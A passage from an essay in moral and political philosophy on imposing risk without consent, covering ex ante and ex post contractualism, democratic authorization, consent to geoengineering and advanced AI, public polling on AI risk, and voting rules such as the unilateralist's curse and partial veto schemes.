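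On an ex post view, the doctors should choose the paralysing vaccine. The chance that the unreliable one saves all one million children is less than one in 10^434, and a child who dies has a stronger objection than one who limps. The ex post view probably treats the unreliable and selective vaccines as equally bad.

Frick ranks the unreliable vaccine first and the selective one last. Suppose that only one child, Ann, had the virus. Anyone who cared only about her would give her the unreliable vaccine, because 9.99 is more than 8. The same choice would be best for each additional child in the same position, up to a million. Whatever happened, the doctors could tell each family that they had done what was best for their child on the evidence they had.

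This is a strong argument, but it would allow a great many deaths. On the same scale, the unreliable vaccine would still be better for each child if it failed 19 percent of the time, which would mean an expected 190,000 deaths. Even if life with a paralysed leg were worth 9.9 rather than 8, the doctors could accept a failure rate just under 1 percent, or nearly 10,000 deaths.

The selective vaccine shows that the ex ante view isn't merely cost-benefit analysis. Its total value is 9.99 million, against 8 million for the paralysing vaccine, so cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But each of the thousand children would lose a life worth 8, whereas each of the others would gain only 2 by avoiding paralysis. On Frick's view, one such child's objection is enough to rule out the selective vaccine.

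### Known and unknown victims

Rüger then supposes that doctors have tested the children's genotypes but a computer failure has destroyed the link between the results and the names. The selective vaccine will still fail the same thousand children. But as far as anyone can tell, each child now has a 0.1 percent chance of being among them, so the ex ante view treats the selective vaccine like the unreliable one. If someone restored the records, using the selective vaccine would become wrong again on this view.

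Philosophers call people like the named children identified victims. Statistical victims are people we expect to be harmed without knowing who they are. Rüger thinks this difference should not matter, and gives the example of a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. Those 25 have thicker glass, so the people inside would survive, but with permanent disfigurement and lives worth 9.5 instead of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the box with thinner glass, contractualism requires you to spare her.

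Now suppose that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Shooting at the weaker box gives each hostage an expected value of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting at the other 25 boxes gives each hostage about 9.52. An ex ante contractualist must therefore choose the shot that is certain to kill someone, to spare 25 people a much smaller harm. Rüger objects that this is the kind of trade contractualism was meant to prevent.

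Frick replies that justification is limited by what people can reasonably find out. He argues that in a similar case where testing the children would be very expensive, the doctors could justify the vaccine to each child as a good bet. On this view, a company can't excuse itself by refusing to run a cheap test. But the view doesn't help much with the opaque boxes, where everyone knows that one particular person is about to die but not who it is.

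Knowing who is in danger can also matter too much. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money to reduce 100 other miners' individual risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives on average. But the trapped miner faces certain death, while each of the others can object only to an extra risk of 2 percentage points, so Frick thinks the company should rescue him.

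With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average. Each person's objection is the same as before, so the ex ante test still favours the one trapped miner. Frick thinks this goes too far and would let other moral principles, such as concern for the number of deaths, override the test. Rüger answers that an ex post contractualist could use the same principles to permit the unreliable vaccine. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, is more sympathetic to the ex ante view, concluding that it captures many intuitions about when to help those at greatest risk instead of the greater number, but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

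### Changing one's mind

Some contractualists try to keep the benefits of the ex ante view while protecting a victim once the danger becomes clear. Fried discusses two cases by Frances Kamm. In the first, a town lets its ambulance speed because this will save five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Kamm permits this because it improves people's chances of survival. In the second, the town also prevents the driver from braking for a pedestrian whenever braking would result in five patients' deaths. Kamm thinks this is wrong even if everyone agreed to it beforehand, because once the ambulance is bearing down on a particular pedestrian, the risk is no longer in her interest.

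James Lenman, another contractualist, argues that a policy has to be acceptable to each person at all times. Frick's Decomposition Test is similar. Steuwer (2021) writes in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* that it requires every action in a policy to be justifiable to everyone when it happens. Researchers therefore could not choose people by lot and then perform a terrible experiment on the losers, even if the lottery improved everyone's prospects. The unreliable vaccine passes the test because no doctor ever gives it to a child knowing that it will fail.

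This gives the pedestrian a veto only at a late stage. She can't stop the town from having a fast ambulance, but she can insist that it brake for her. That is attractive, but Fried doubts that the distinction between certain and uncertain harm can justify such different treatment. Pulling the trigger of a loaded gun is not quite certain to kill, since the gun may jam. And if a flu vaccine kills one person in a million, giving it to ten million people puts each at tiny risk, yet we expect ten to die. Fried criticises Lenman for judging one person's drive leniently because the risk is small, while demanding more of a government that sets speed limits.

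Another approach is to judge whether those who impose a risk have taken enough care. Scanlon would let a company build new transmission towers, even though some workers may suffer injuries as painful as Jones's, provided it takes adequate precautions. Rahul Kumar would permit air travel if the rules require due care and give anyone injured a claim to compensation. These conditions are sensible as regulation, but they don't set a limit on how much care is required. Suppose an extra inspection would cost each of 100 million passengers a dollar and save one farmer's arm. No passenger's dollar outweighs an arm, so an ex post contractualist would seem to require the inspection, then the next one, until hardly anyone could afford to fly. Stopping sooner because the inspections cost too much in total would mean adding up costs to different people, which contractualists reject. Fried suspects that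 many of their proposals do this while calling it something else.

### The doomed and the unlucky

Steuwer divides the cases differently, by whether the victim's fate is already settled. In one example, officials must avert a disaster by releasing a hazard over either Florida, where Bob Johnson will lose a leg, or California, where exactly one of 40 million residents will die. If the Californian victim will be whoever has a certain genetic predisposition, that person is already doomed, and Steuwer thinks he or she has a full objection even though nobody knows who it is. If a truly random roulette wheel will determine the victim, each Californian can object only to a one-in-forty-million risk. Steuwer would therefore release the hazard over Florida in the first case and over California in the second.

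On this view, losing the doctors' records would not make the selective vaccine acceptable, and hiding the hostages would not make it right to shoot one of them. Steuwer also cites a story, possibly untrue, about a Pacific air base in the Second World War where only one airman in four survived his missions. If half the planes had carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, the other half could have stayed behind, and the survival rate would have doubled. The base rejected the plan, which Steuwer attributes to the horror of dooming people.

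But the distinction requires some events to be truly random. Rüger doubts that such randomness exists, and thinks that a moral theory should not depend on it. If earlier causes determine every event, they already determine whom the debris will hit next year, and Steuwer's view would apparently forbid as much as the ex post view. Steuwer accepts that whether a vaccine is permissible may depend on whether its rare deaths come from random mutations or from genes that patients already have.

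The ex post view, like a de minimis threshold, can give different answers depending on whether a state decides as a whole or its districts decide separately. Suppose a chemical would stop a pollutant from making every Californian lose a little finger, but would expose each resident to an independent one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63 percent for the whole state, but just over 1 percent for Santa Barbara County, which has 450,000 people. An ex post contractualist who discounts unlikely deaths might let every county use the chemical but forbid the state to do so, although each resident would face the same risk either way. Steuwer asks whom the state would wrong by using it.

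In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) looks for a principled distinction within the ex post view. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person in front of you, or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. The chance of killing one person is the same. Zameska would destroy the box, because we owe justification to actual people and the box may be empty. The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it might contain a hundred people. Zameska grants that this looks extremely implausible and might count against contractualism itself.

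### When everyone shares the same fate

Steuwer's last option for saving Bob Johnson's leg is a gas that has a one-in-forty-million chance of killing all 40 million Californians and otherwise harms nobody. As with the roulette wheel, the expected number of deaths is one and each resident faces the same risk. An ex ante contractualist who permits the wheel must therefore permit the gas. Steuwer's own view gives the same answer when the outcome is truly random. If the gas's effect is already determined but unknown, either everyone is doomed or nobody is, and officials would presumably have to rely on the one-in-forty-million estimate.

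The implications of the ex post view depend on how it treats improbable harms. A version that gives every possible death its full weight forbids the gas, but it also forbids every drive to the shops. A version that counts only foreseeable harms would probably permit the gas, since there will very likely be no victim. It would then require grounding planes to prevent ten injuries while permitting an act that risks 40 million lives. Steuwer argues that an ex post contractualist can avoid this result only by letting the Californians' small objections add up, and it is then hard to explain why the football viewers' objections may not add up against Jones.

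Contractualism has trouble here partly because its central complaint is about burdening some people for the benefit of others. If everyone lives or dies together and shares the benefits equally, nobody is burdened for someone else's benefit, and the choice is more like one person's gamble with her own life. On Rüger's scale, a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, or 80 million expected deaths, would be in each person's interest if success made every life just over 1 percent better.

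People also could not object that there would be no survivors to carry on. Scanlon excludes appeals to the impersonal badness of an outcome, and on Zameska's reading, people who will never exist cannot supply objections either. A living person could still object to losing her children or the future of her life's work, but the ex ante view would discount that loss just as it discounts her death.

When the benefits are unequal, a person who gains nothing from the gamble expects to lose 0.1 on the same scale. If anyone who expects to lose may reject a risk, she can stop it alone, as Morgan-Knapp could stop the drilling. But if objections have to be compared, hers may fail. Suppose the gamble is a line of medical research that would save one dying patient if it didn't kill everyone. The patient would expect to lose 9.9 if the research were stopped, which is 99 times what any other individual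 would expect to lose if it continued. The patient's objection to stopping it would therefore outweigh those of 8 billion people taken one at a time. The forum essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF* raises a related question about charity, which is how anyone who moves money from malaria prevention to reducing existential risk could justify that to a desperately poor person who may die as a result.

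The person who could not veto the research would thus be subject to a rule that gives one patient something close to a veto over stopping it. Steuwer would let weaker objections combine when each is strong enough to be relevant to the objection they oppose. The 8 billion people might then prevail, but only if a 1 percent chance of death is serious enough to weigh against certain death.

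## Can a democratic decision stand in for everyone's consent?

Democratic authorization is permission that comes from a collective decision procedure instead of from each affected person. If a town's 10,000 residents voted on a chemical plant and a simple majority was enough to approve it, each resident would have a say without having a veto. The vote would also add residents' objections together, which Scanlon does not allow.

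Someone who defends the plant by citing the vote might mean that the town has consented, so its residents have in effect given permission. Or she might admit that those who voted no have not given permission, but claim that the vote entitles the town to go ahead without it.

### Does a town consent when it votes?

Groups seem to agree to things. When a trade union accepts a pay offer after a ballot, the employer has the union's agreement, and the deal covers members who voted against it. A town also has an established way of making decisions, so perhaps it can agree to a risk. Arguably, people who vote also accept that they may lose.

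But a union member can resign far more easily than a resident can move away. Taking part in the vote is also poor evidence of consent. A resident who opposes the plant will vote against it because that is her best chance of stopping it, whatever she thinks of the procedure. If voting no and staying at home both count as consenting to the result, she has no way to refuse. Wong notes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that group consent remains controversial, partly because it is unclear what would justify it.

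The case for letting a vote override missing consent rests on the fact that either decision will burden someone, not on treating a no as a hidden yes. Rejecting a power plant, for example, would deprive other residents of jobs or electricity. If 6,000 people want the plant and 4,000 do not, letting the 4,000 decide would give each of their votes more weight than a supporter's vote. The losing side also keeps some power, because it can campaign to close the plant after the next election.

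Wong describes how three climate researchers, Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, moved toward this position. In 2009 they wanted researchers who experiment on the climate to obtain informed consent. By 2013 they had rejected the medical model of consent for such experiments and argued instead that decisions about them are legitimate if made by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights.

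This is a more accurate account of the people who said no. But the condition about moral rights could bring back the individual veto problem. If people have a right not to have others endanger their lives without their consent, and votes cannot override that right, an institution that respects it still needs each person's consent.

### Voting on other people's lives

A majority may raise taxes on people who voted against the increase, but hardly anyone thinks a majority of any size may vote to take a resident's kidney. She could donate the kidney herself, just as the repairman could volunteer to enter the machine room, but her neighbours cannot donate it for her. Likewise, it seems that only she can waive her claim not to be killed, which is a serious problem for the idea of collective consent.

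Yet ordinary democratic decisions can lead to deaths. Suppose a country of ten million people raises its speed limit, and two more people die on the roads each year as a result. Most people would accept that a parliament may do this, even though some of the dead may have opposed the change. One explanation is that the law raises the average person's yearly risk of death by only one in five million, that nearly everyone uses the roads, and that parliament can lower the limit again.

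The explanation works less well as the danger grows. If a parliament approved an experiment with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone in one valley, the people there would have a strong complaint even if 90 percent of the country had voted for it. Philosophers disagree about where between these cases a majority's authority ends.

Wong distinguishes legitimacy from moral justification. An institution may be entitled to decide whether to run a risk, but whoever imposes a significant risk still owes a justification to each person exposed. The people in the valley could therefore accept that parliament was the right body to decide and still say that it had wronged them. Wong concentrates on legitimacy, so he does not say what would answer their complaint.

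### Who should have a vote?

A town might approve a plant by 9,000 votes to 1,000 because the wind carries the smoke to the next town, whose residents have no vote. Political theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs in the voting group. Another vote cannot settle it, because someone would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the political theorist F. G. Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory has no solution to disputes over who should vote.

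The most popular answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, points out that on the obvious reading, who is affected depends on what the voters decide. People downwind of the plant would apparently have a claim to vote only if the town approved it, since otherwise they would breathe no smoke. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom a possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything.

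That result is awkward for a village speed limit, but much less so for a risk of human extinction, which affects everyone on any reading of the principle. The United States has about 340 million of the world's 8 billion people, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out about 96 percent of those at risk.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to the people whom a law or government binds. It explains why Americans choose the Congress that taxes them. It would also let Americans alone decide what American AI companies may build, even though a bad decision could kill a Kenyan whom American company law does not bind. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that neither principle fits every case. The all-affected principle seems to fit the AI case better.

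A worldwide vote need not give everyone's vote equal weight. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more voting weight the more a decision affects them. Everyone's life is at stake in a decision that risks extinction, though a child has more years to lose and a dying patient might have more to gain from a medical discovery. They also discuss a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca to give everyone the same total amount of voting power and let them divide it among decisions. Someone terrified of AI could use all of hers on a decision about AI, which would give her more influence over it than people who divided theirs, but not a veto.

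People who do not exist yet cannot vote. It is unclear whether the all-affected principle even covers them, because if humanity dies out, no later generations will exist to be affected by the decision.

Even if everyone alive could vote, that would not show that a vote is the right way to decide. *Proximity Principle Adieu* points out that both principles tell us only who should vote on the matters that ought to go to a vote, and that other principles must determine what those matters are. A worldwide majority might have no more right to risk a minority's lives than a national one.

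### Wong's three models of consent

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, is the closest comparison that has been worked out in detail. If a government sprayed sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, for example, nobody on Earth could opt out. Under the Oxford Principles, a proposed set of rules for geoengineering, researchers should wherever possible notify and consult the people their work affects, and "ideally" obtain their prior informed consent. Wong considers three possible meanings of consent here.

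Wong doubts that anyone could obtain explicit consent, the kind a patient gives a surgeon, from every person on Earth or expect them all to say yes, and nobody can obtain it from future generations. Scientists are also too uncertain about the effects to inform people fully, and agreement is hardly voluntary if those who refuse will be exposed anyway.

Implied consent is consent that others infer from how people behave in similar situations. If people accept the dangers of flying, an official might conclude that they accept any technology that is no more dangerous. Wong objects that this requires an objective measure of risk, which is hard to apply when nobody knows the probabilities. The inference also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and that the values they show as customers carry over to public decisions. The experts who compare the risks could then decide what everyone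 else had consented to. These objections apply equally to inferring consent from the popularity of AI products, since using a chatbot for everyday tasks does not show that someone accepts a risk of extinction.

Hypothetical consent doesn't require asking anyone, but Wong points out that if its force comes from the fairness of the imagined conditions, one could appeal directly to fairness instead. Geoengineering might also change the conditions of human life so deeply that people's views about it would depend on their whole idea of a good society. Reasonable people have incompatible ideas about that, so it is hard to describe imagined conditions that all of them would accept.

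Wong argues that the model of consent people favour depends on their view of democracy. Supporters of participatory democracy, who want everyone subject to a decision to deliberate about it and assent, will ask for explicit consent. Supporters of representative democracy may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide. One could therefore derive a model of consent from a theory of democracy, or choose a model that suits the technology and the political beliefs of the people it affects. Both approaches are difficult for a worldwide risk, because people in different countries disagree about how they should be governed.

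### Häggström's election

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi ride. You are in the back with two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, but Häggström, a mathematician, notes that the driver at least asked. He contrasts this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked few or none of the world's 8 billion people. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the nearest parallel to deploying superhuman AI.

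Häggström wants "democratically legitimate collective consent" rather than each person's informed consent. He accepts Hansson's argument that giving everyone a veto would amount to prohibiting projects that affect many people. Collective consent would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and voters who understand the subject. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

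He argues partly that AI would disrupt the labour market and transform society even if nothing went catastrophically wrong. This is a good reason to want an election, since majorities regularly decide how an economy should work. It is less clear that an election could authorize the risk of death. Suppose your two relatives outvote you in the taxi. They would be risking their own lives too, so they would not be sacrificing you for their own safety, but most people would still think the driver should stop. The answer might change if one of them were bleeding badly and those five minutes could save him. What the majority would lose by waiting seems to matter at least as much as its being a majority.

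It is also hard to say what a well-informed voter would know. Häggström stipulates the odds that the taxi will crash, but says no reliable estimate exists of the risk of releasing a new AI model. Campaigns could explain why experts disagree and how far apart their estimates are, but two equally well-informed voters might still believe they were voting on very different levels of risk.

### "Strong public buy-in"

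The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, also makes public agreement a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It calls for a prohibition on development until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and that people can control the result, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed it.

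This proposal reverses the present default, under which companies may go ahead unless someone stops them. It gives something like a veto to the public as a whole, but not to any individual. Lifting the ban would require scientists to agree that the work was safe, as well as public support. But the statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority counts as strong, or how to measure public support.

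Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Anthony Aguirre, director of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." Aguirre added that the institute had asked, and that people found it unacceptable. The institute had asked only American adults, 2,000 of them, between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Of these, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That goes too far, because some of the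 95 percent may have had no opinion, and people who don't support unregulated development don't necessarily oppose a race.

### What later polls found

American polls from the autumn of 2026 show widespread worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 percent chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slow.

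Opinion is more divided elsewhere. A September 2026 Politico poll covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*, 45 to 51 percent of respondents in each country said AI had gone far enough and should slow down, while 31 to 40 percent wanted more powerful models for their benefits. Between 55 and 65 percent rated the risk that AI would destroy humanity as at least moderate.

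These six countries contain less than a tenth of the world's population. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports a Gallup survey in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found people in Southeast Asia the most optimistic and the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI. These findings make it unsafe to assume that the rest of the world shares Americans' fears, although people can like AI in general without accepting a risk of extinction.

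People's answers also depend on the alternatives they are offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey in which an advocacy group asked 1,007 likely American voters mostly to choose between two policies. They preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 66 to 21 percent. 57 percent wanted to ban a local data centre if it would otherwise be built without AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent did if it would be built with mandatory safeguards. Yet according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), more than two-thirds of American voters supported a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. These results need not conflict, since someone may support a ban when asked about it alone and still prefer strict standards when they are an option.

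None of these questions asked people to accept a stated chance of extinction in return for a stated benefit, so even a favourable answer would be poor evidence of consent. An unfavourable answer may count for more, because in medicine a refusal usually stands even when the patient is badly informed. The comparison is imperfect, since a patient who refuses treatment gives up only her own benefits, while a majority that refuses AI also denies its benefits to people who wanted them. Still, it is hard to claim that the public has consented if most people say no.

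### Which institution could give permission?

A poll can't authorize anything by itself, because most people are never asked, and those who answer have no reason to think their answers will settle the matter.

A referendum would at least give every voter a say and bind the government to the result. But the public could only accept or reject a ready-made proposal, which was Hansson's main complaint about informed consent. The vote would also have to come early. Wong mentions the worry that geoengineering research creates an "institutional momentum" toward deployment, and if an AI system could become dangerous during training, a vote on whether to release it would be too late. Even if someone could organise a worldwide referendum, and 60 percent of 5.5 billion adult voters said yes, 2.2 billion people would still have refused.

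A legislature can hold hearings, amend proposals and supervise companies for years, but its members are elected on many issues, and AI is rarely the main one. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about one in thirteen of those who expected extinction included it. The subject became more prominent later in the year, but an election with voters like these would be far from the one Häggström wants.

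Votes for or against data centres don't show what voters think about extinction. Data centres featured in major American races in 2026, as Ortutay and Sanders note, but a resident may oppose one because of its noise or its effect on her electricity bill.

The law may also limit what a legislature can permit. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life in international human rights law obliges states to act against a possible extinction risk from AI, even without scientific certainty. If they are right, a parliament could not meet this duty just by voting to let companies proceed. But the argument relies on the precautionary principle, whose legal content is disputed, and a duty to reduce a risk does not specify how much may remain.

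A citizens' assembly would deal best with the problem of information. Organisers would choose perhaps a hundred people by lot, who would question experts and deliberate for several weeks before deciding. But nobody else would have taken part or chosen the members. Small minorities would often be missing, too. A group making up one in a thousand of the population has about a 90 percent chance of having no member in an assembly of a hundred. An assembly could give a parliament or the voters excellent advice, but its members have no obvious authority to accept a risk of death on anyone else's behalf.

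These bodies are usually national. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence until people can mitigate its dangers. The United States and China would at first govern the treaty through an executive council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as realistic but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

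The two countries contain little more than a fifth of the world's people, and China's citizens cannot vote their government out. This lack of representation matters less while the council is preventing a risk, though even the halt would disadvantage people who had no say, such as patients who might have benefited from more capable AI. It would matter more if the council lifted the halt, because it would then be accepting a risk of death on behalf of billions of people it did not represent. One could require a larger majority or give every state a veto, but a state's agreement would still not be the agreement of each person who lives there.

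### Who decides now

AI companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No election or law required the delay. People who fear advanced AI may welcome it, but Anthropic had the same authority to start on time.

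Elected governments could intervene, but treating their inaction as the public's consent would repeat the mistake of reading agreement into the silence of a factory's neighbours. Ortutay and Sanders report that company leaders had called for a slowdown to let regulation catch up, and that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. Trump won an election, and voters can replace his party. But the 2024 campaign was not about whether to risk extinction, and in the same poll 67 percent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

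The public does not seem to want companies in charge either. Quinnipiac found that only 24 percent of Americans had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a survey analysis by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Americans ranked technology companies fourth among those who should determine the development of superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. People outside the United States have even less influence. A Kenyan who wanted Anthropic to abandon its next model could not vote for the company's board or for the government that regulates it.

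## What rules lie between a veto for everyone and a simple majority?

Under majority rule, people who live too far from a chemical plant to breathe its fumes can outvote the few who live beside it. If everyone has a veto, the neighbours can stop the plant, but so can any one of the distant residents. Varelius, replying to Hansson, argues that collective consent need not take either form. He thinks a veto has some uses in groups, and that where it is unsuitable, a person's power over a decision should depend on how much she has at stake.

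Varelius doesn't think that owning something always gives a person a veto over its use. He thinks a landowner has no veto if the land means nothing to her and other people can survive only by using it. He also denies that owning oneself gives a person a veto over everything that affects her body, because she would then have moral duties only when she wanted them. In a war or a natural disaster, other people's claims might be strong enough to outweigh even a person's claim to her own life. He compares what people have at stake by adapting a method that legal theorists devised for grading the harm done by crimes.

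### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, base a theory of democracy on the similar principle that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. They measure stakes by the effect on a person's flourishing, so a resident gets no extra votes for being terrified of phone masts. When stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, each person gets one vote. When a decision affects only one person, she has all the power, so a patient's veto over her own operation is an extreme case of the same principle.

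Suppose a plant would bring 1 unit of benefit to each of 9,000 residents and 12 units of harm to each of the other 1,000, who live nearest. The plant wins by nine to one if everyone has an equal vote, but loses by 12,000 to 9,000 if votes are weighted by stakes. If the plant instead did 100 units of harm to a single neighbour and brought 1 unit of benefit to each of the other 9,999 residents, she would lose even the weighted vote, by 9,999 to 100.

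Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if people vote according to their interests, such weights rank the options by total benefit, or by a total that gives extra weight to the worse off. They see this as a merit, but it is less appealing to anyone who turned to consent because adding up benefits lets the Swedish factory endanger its neighbours. Angell and Huseby also hold that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects her interests, regardless of her weight in other decisions. A district that has lost three votes about hazardous plants would therefore get no extra say over a fourth plant, unless that plant would do it more harm.

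### When honest people make mistakes

Blocking power also affects which mistakes a group tends to make. Suppose ten countries could each carry out a project that would affect them all. Each tries to judge honestly whether the project would do more good than harm, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting this wrong. If any country may act alone, a bad project goes ahead unless all ten judge it correctly, so its chance of going ahead is

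1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 percent.

If any single country can instead block the project, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will block a good project.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call the tendency toward rash action the unilateralist's curse. In one of their examples, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. The landowner Thomas Austin did in 1859, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

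The curse arises even when agents are unselfish and have no general bias toward action. In the model, each agent's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error, and she acts if her estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16 percent of the time, but at least one of four agents does so about half the time.

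When everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic agent decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays in the underworld. Even a town of honest people might not be able to keep its vetoes safely. Holdouts refuse because they want a better deal, but the ten countries want only the common good and still lose about two good projects in three.

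In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) describes a related failure in property. On a commons, such as open pasture, nobody can keep anyone else out, so people overuse the land. In an anticommons, too many people can keep others out, so the resource goes to waste. His main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where many shops stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavements. Scholars have since re-examined this evidence, for example in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons*.

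An anticommons can arise without anyone making a mistake, because owners can hold out for too much money, as happened at Guidacres. Heller adds that gathering scattered rights into a usable bundle can be "brutal and slow", which suggests that a town should be careful about granting vetoes it may later want to revoke.

### Requiring some approvals but not all

Between these extremes, a group can require some number of approvals, *k*, from its *n* members. With the same ten countries, the chances of each mistake are:

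| Approvals needed | Chance that a bad project passes | Chance that a good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 3 | 7% | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| 8 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7% |
| 9 | 1 in 110 million | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% |

Lowering the requirement from ten approvals to eight saves most of the good projects, and a bad one still almost never passes. The best requirement depends on how much worse it is to pass a bad project than to lose a good one. If good and bad projects are equally common, requiring eight approvals instead of seven is worthwhile only if passing a bad project is more than 9⁴, or 6,561, times as bad as losing a good one. Requiring ten instead of nine is worthwhile only if it is more than 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as bad. Buchanan and Tullock also gave a reason for stopping short of unanimity, but theirs was the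 time and effort needed to reach agreement, which doesn't apply here because nobody bargains.

The calculation is much less impressive if the countries make the same mistakes. Suppose they all rely on one climate model, and there is a 5 percent chance that a flaw in it misleads all ten. Then at least 5 percent of bad projects will pass, even if every country must approve. If each country is still wrong 10 percent of the time overall, a veto for everyone stops 45 percent of good projects instead of 65 percent. With shared errors, vetoes therefore block fewer good projects but also let more bad ones through. Requiring another country's approval adds little safety if that country relies on the same evidence as the others.

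Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among those able to act, which they expect to reduce bias if people's biases are at least partly independent. They note that it may seem morally better to include everyone affected in the vote, since two of three capable agents might favour a project that millions of others oppose. They also advise anyone who can block a project alone to allow for the unilateralist's curse. For example, a country's veto matters only when all the other countries have approved. If those countries are competent, their approval is evidence that the vetoing country is too pessimistic.

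This advice could also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and colleagues admit more deference might not have improved history. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures.

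### Mistakes and losses

The advice to defer applies to a country that may have misread the evidence about the common good, but not to one that refuses because the project would ruin its harvests. Nine other countries may be right that the project does more good than harm overall, but that gives the tenth no reason to think its own farmers will be safe.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose a rule that separates these reasons for refusing. Each member votes yes, no or veto, and a reform passes if a majority vote yes and nobody vetoes. In their model, some members would lose from the reform whether or not it is sound, and they always veto. Others would welcome a sound reform but have only partial evidence about whether this one is, and they veto only when the available evidence is strongly skewed.

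Under unanimity, by contrast, a member who has doubts can express them only by blocking the reform. Because her vote matters only if everyone else approves, she may conclude that the others know better and keep her doubts to herself. An ordinary no vote lets her reveal what she knows without blocking the reform on her own. Bouton and colleagues prove that, in their model, the rule is at least as good as both unanimity and majority rule at passing reforms exactly when they would leave nobody worse off, and is always better than at least one of them.

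This rule makes better use of what people know but still gives each person a veto. It would suit a small board, but in a town of 10,000 somebody would almost always expect to lose from a proposal and veto it.

### Weitzman's rule for geoengineering

A large group could instead let a substantial minority block a project. Weitzman's *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015) works out such a rule for solar geoengineering, which would reflect sunlight to cool the Earth.

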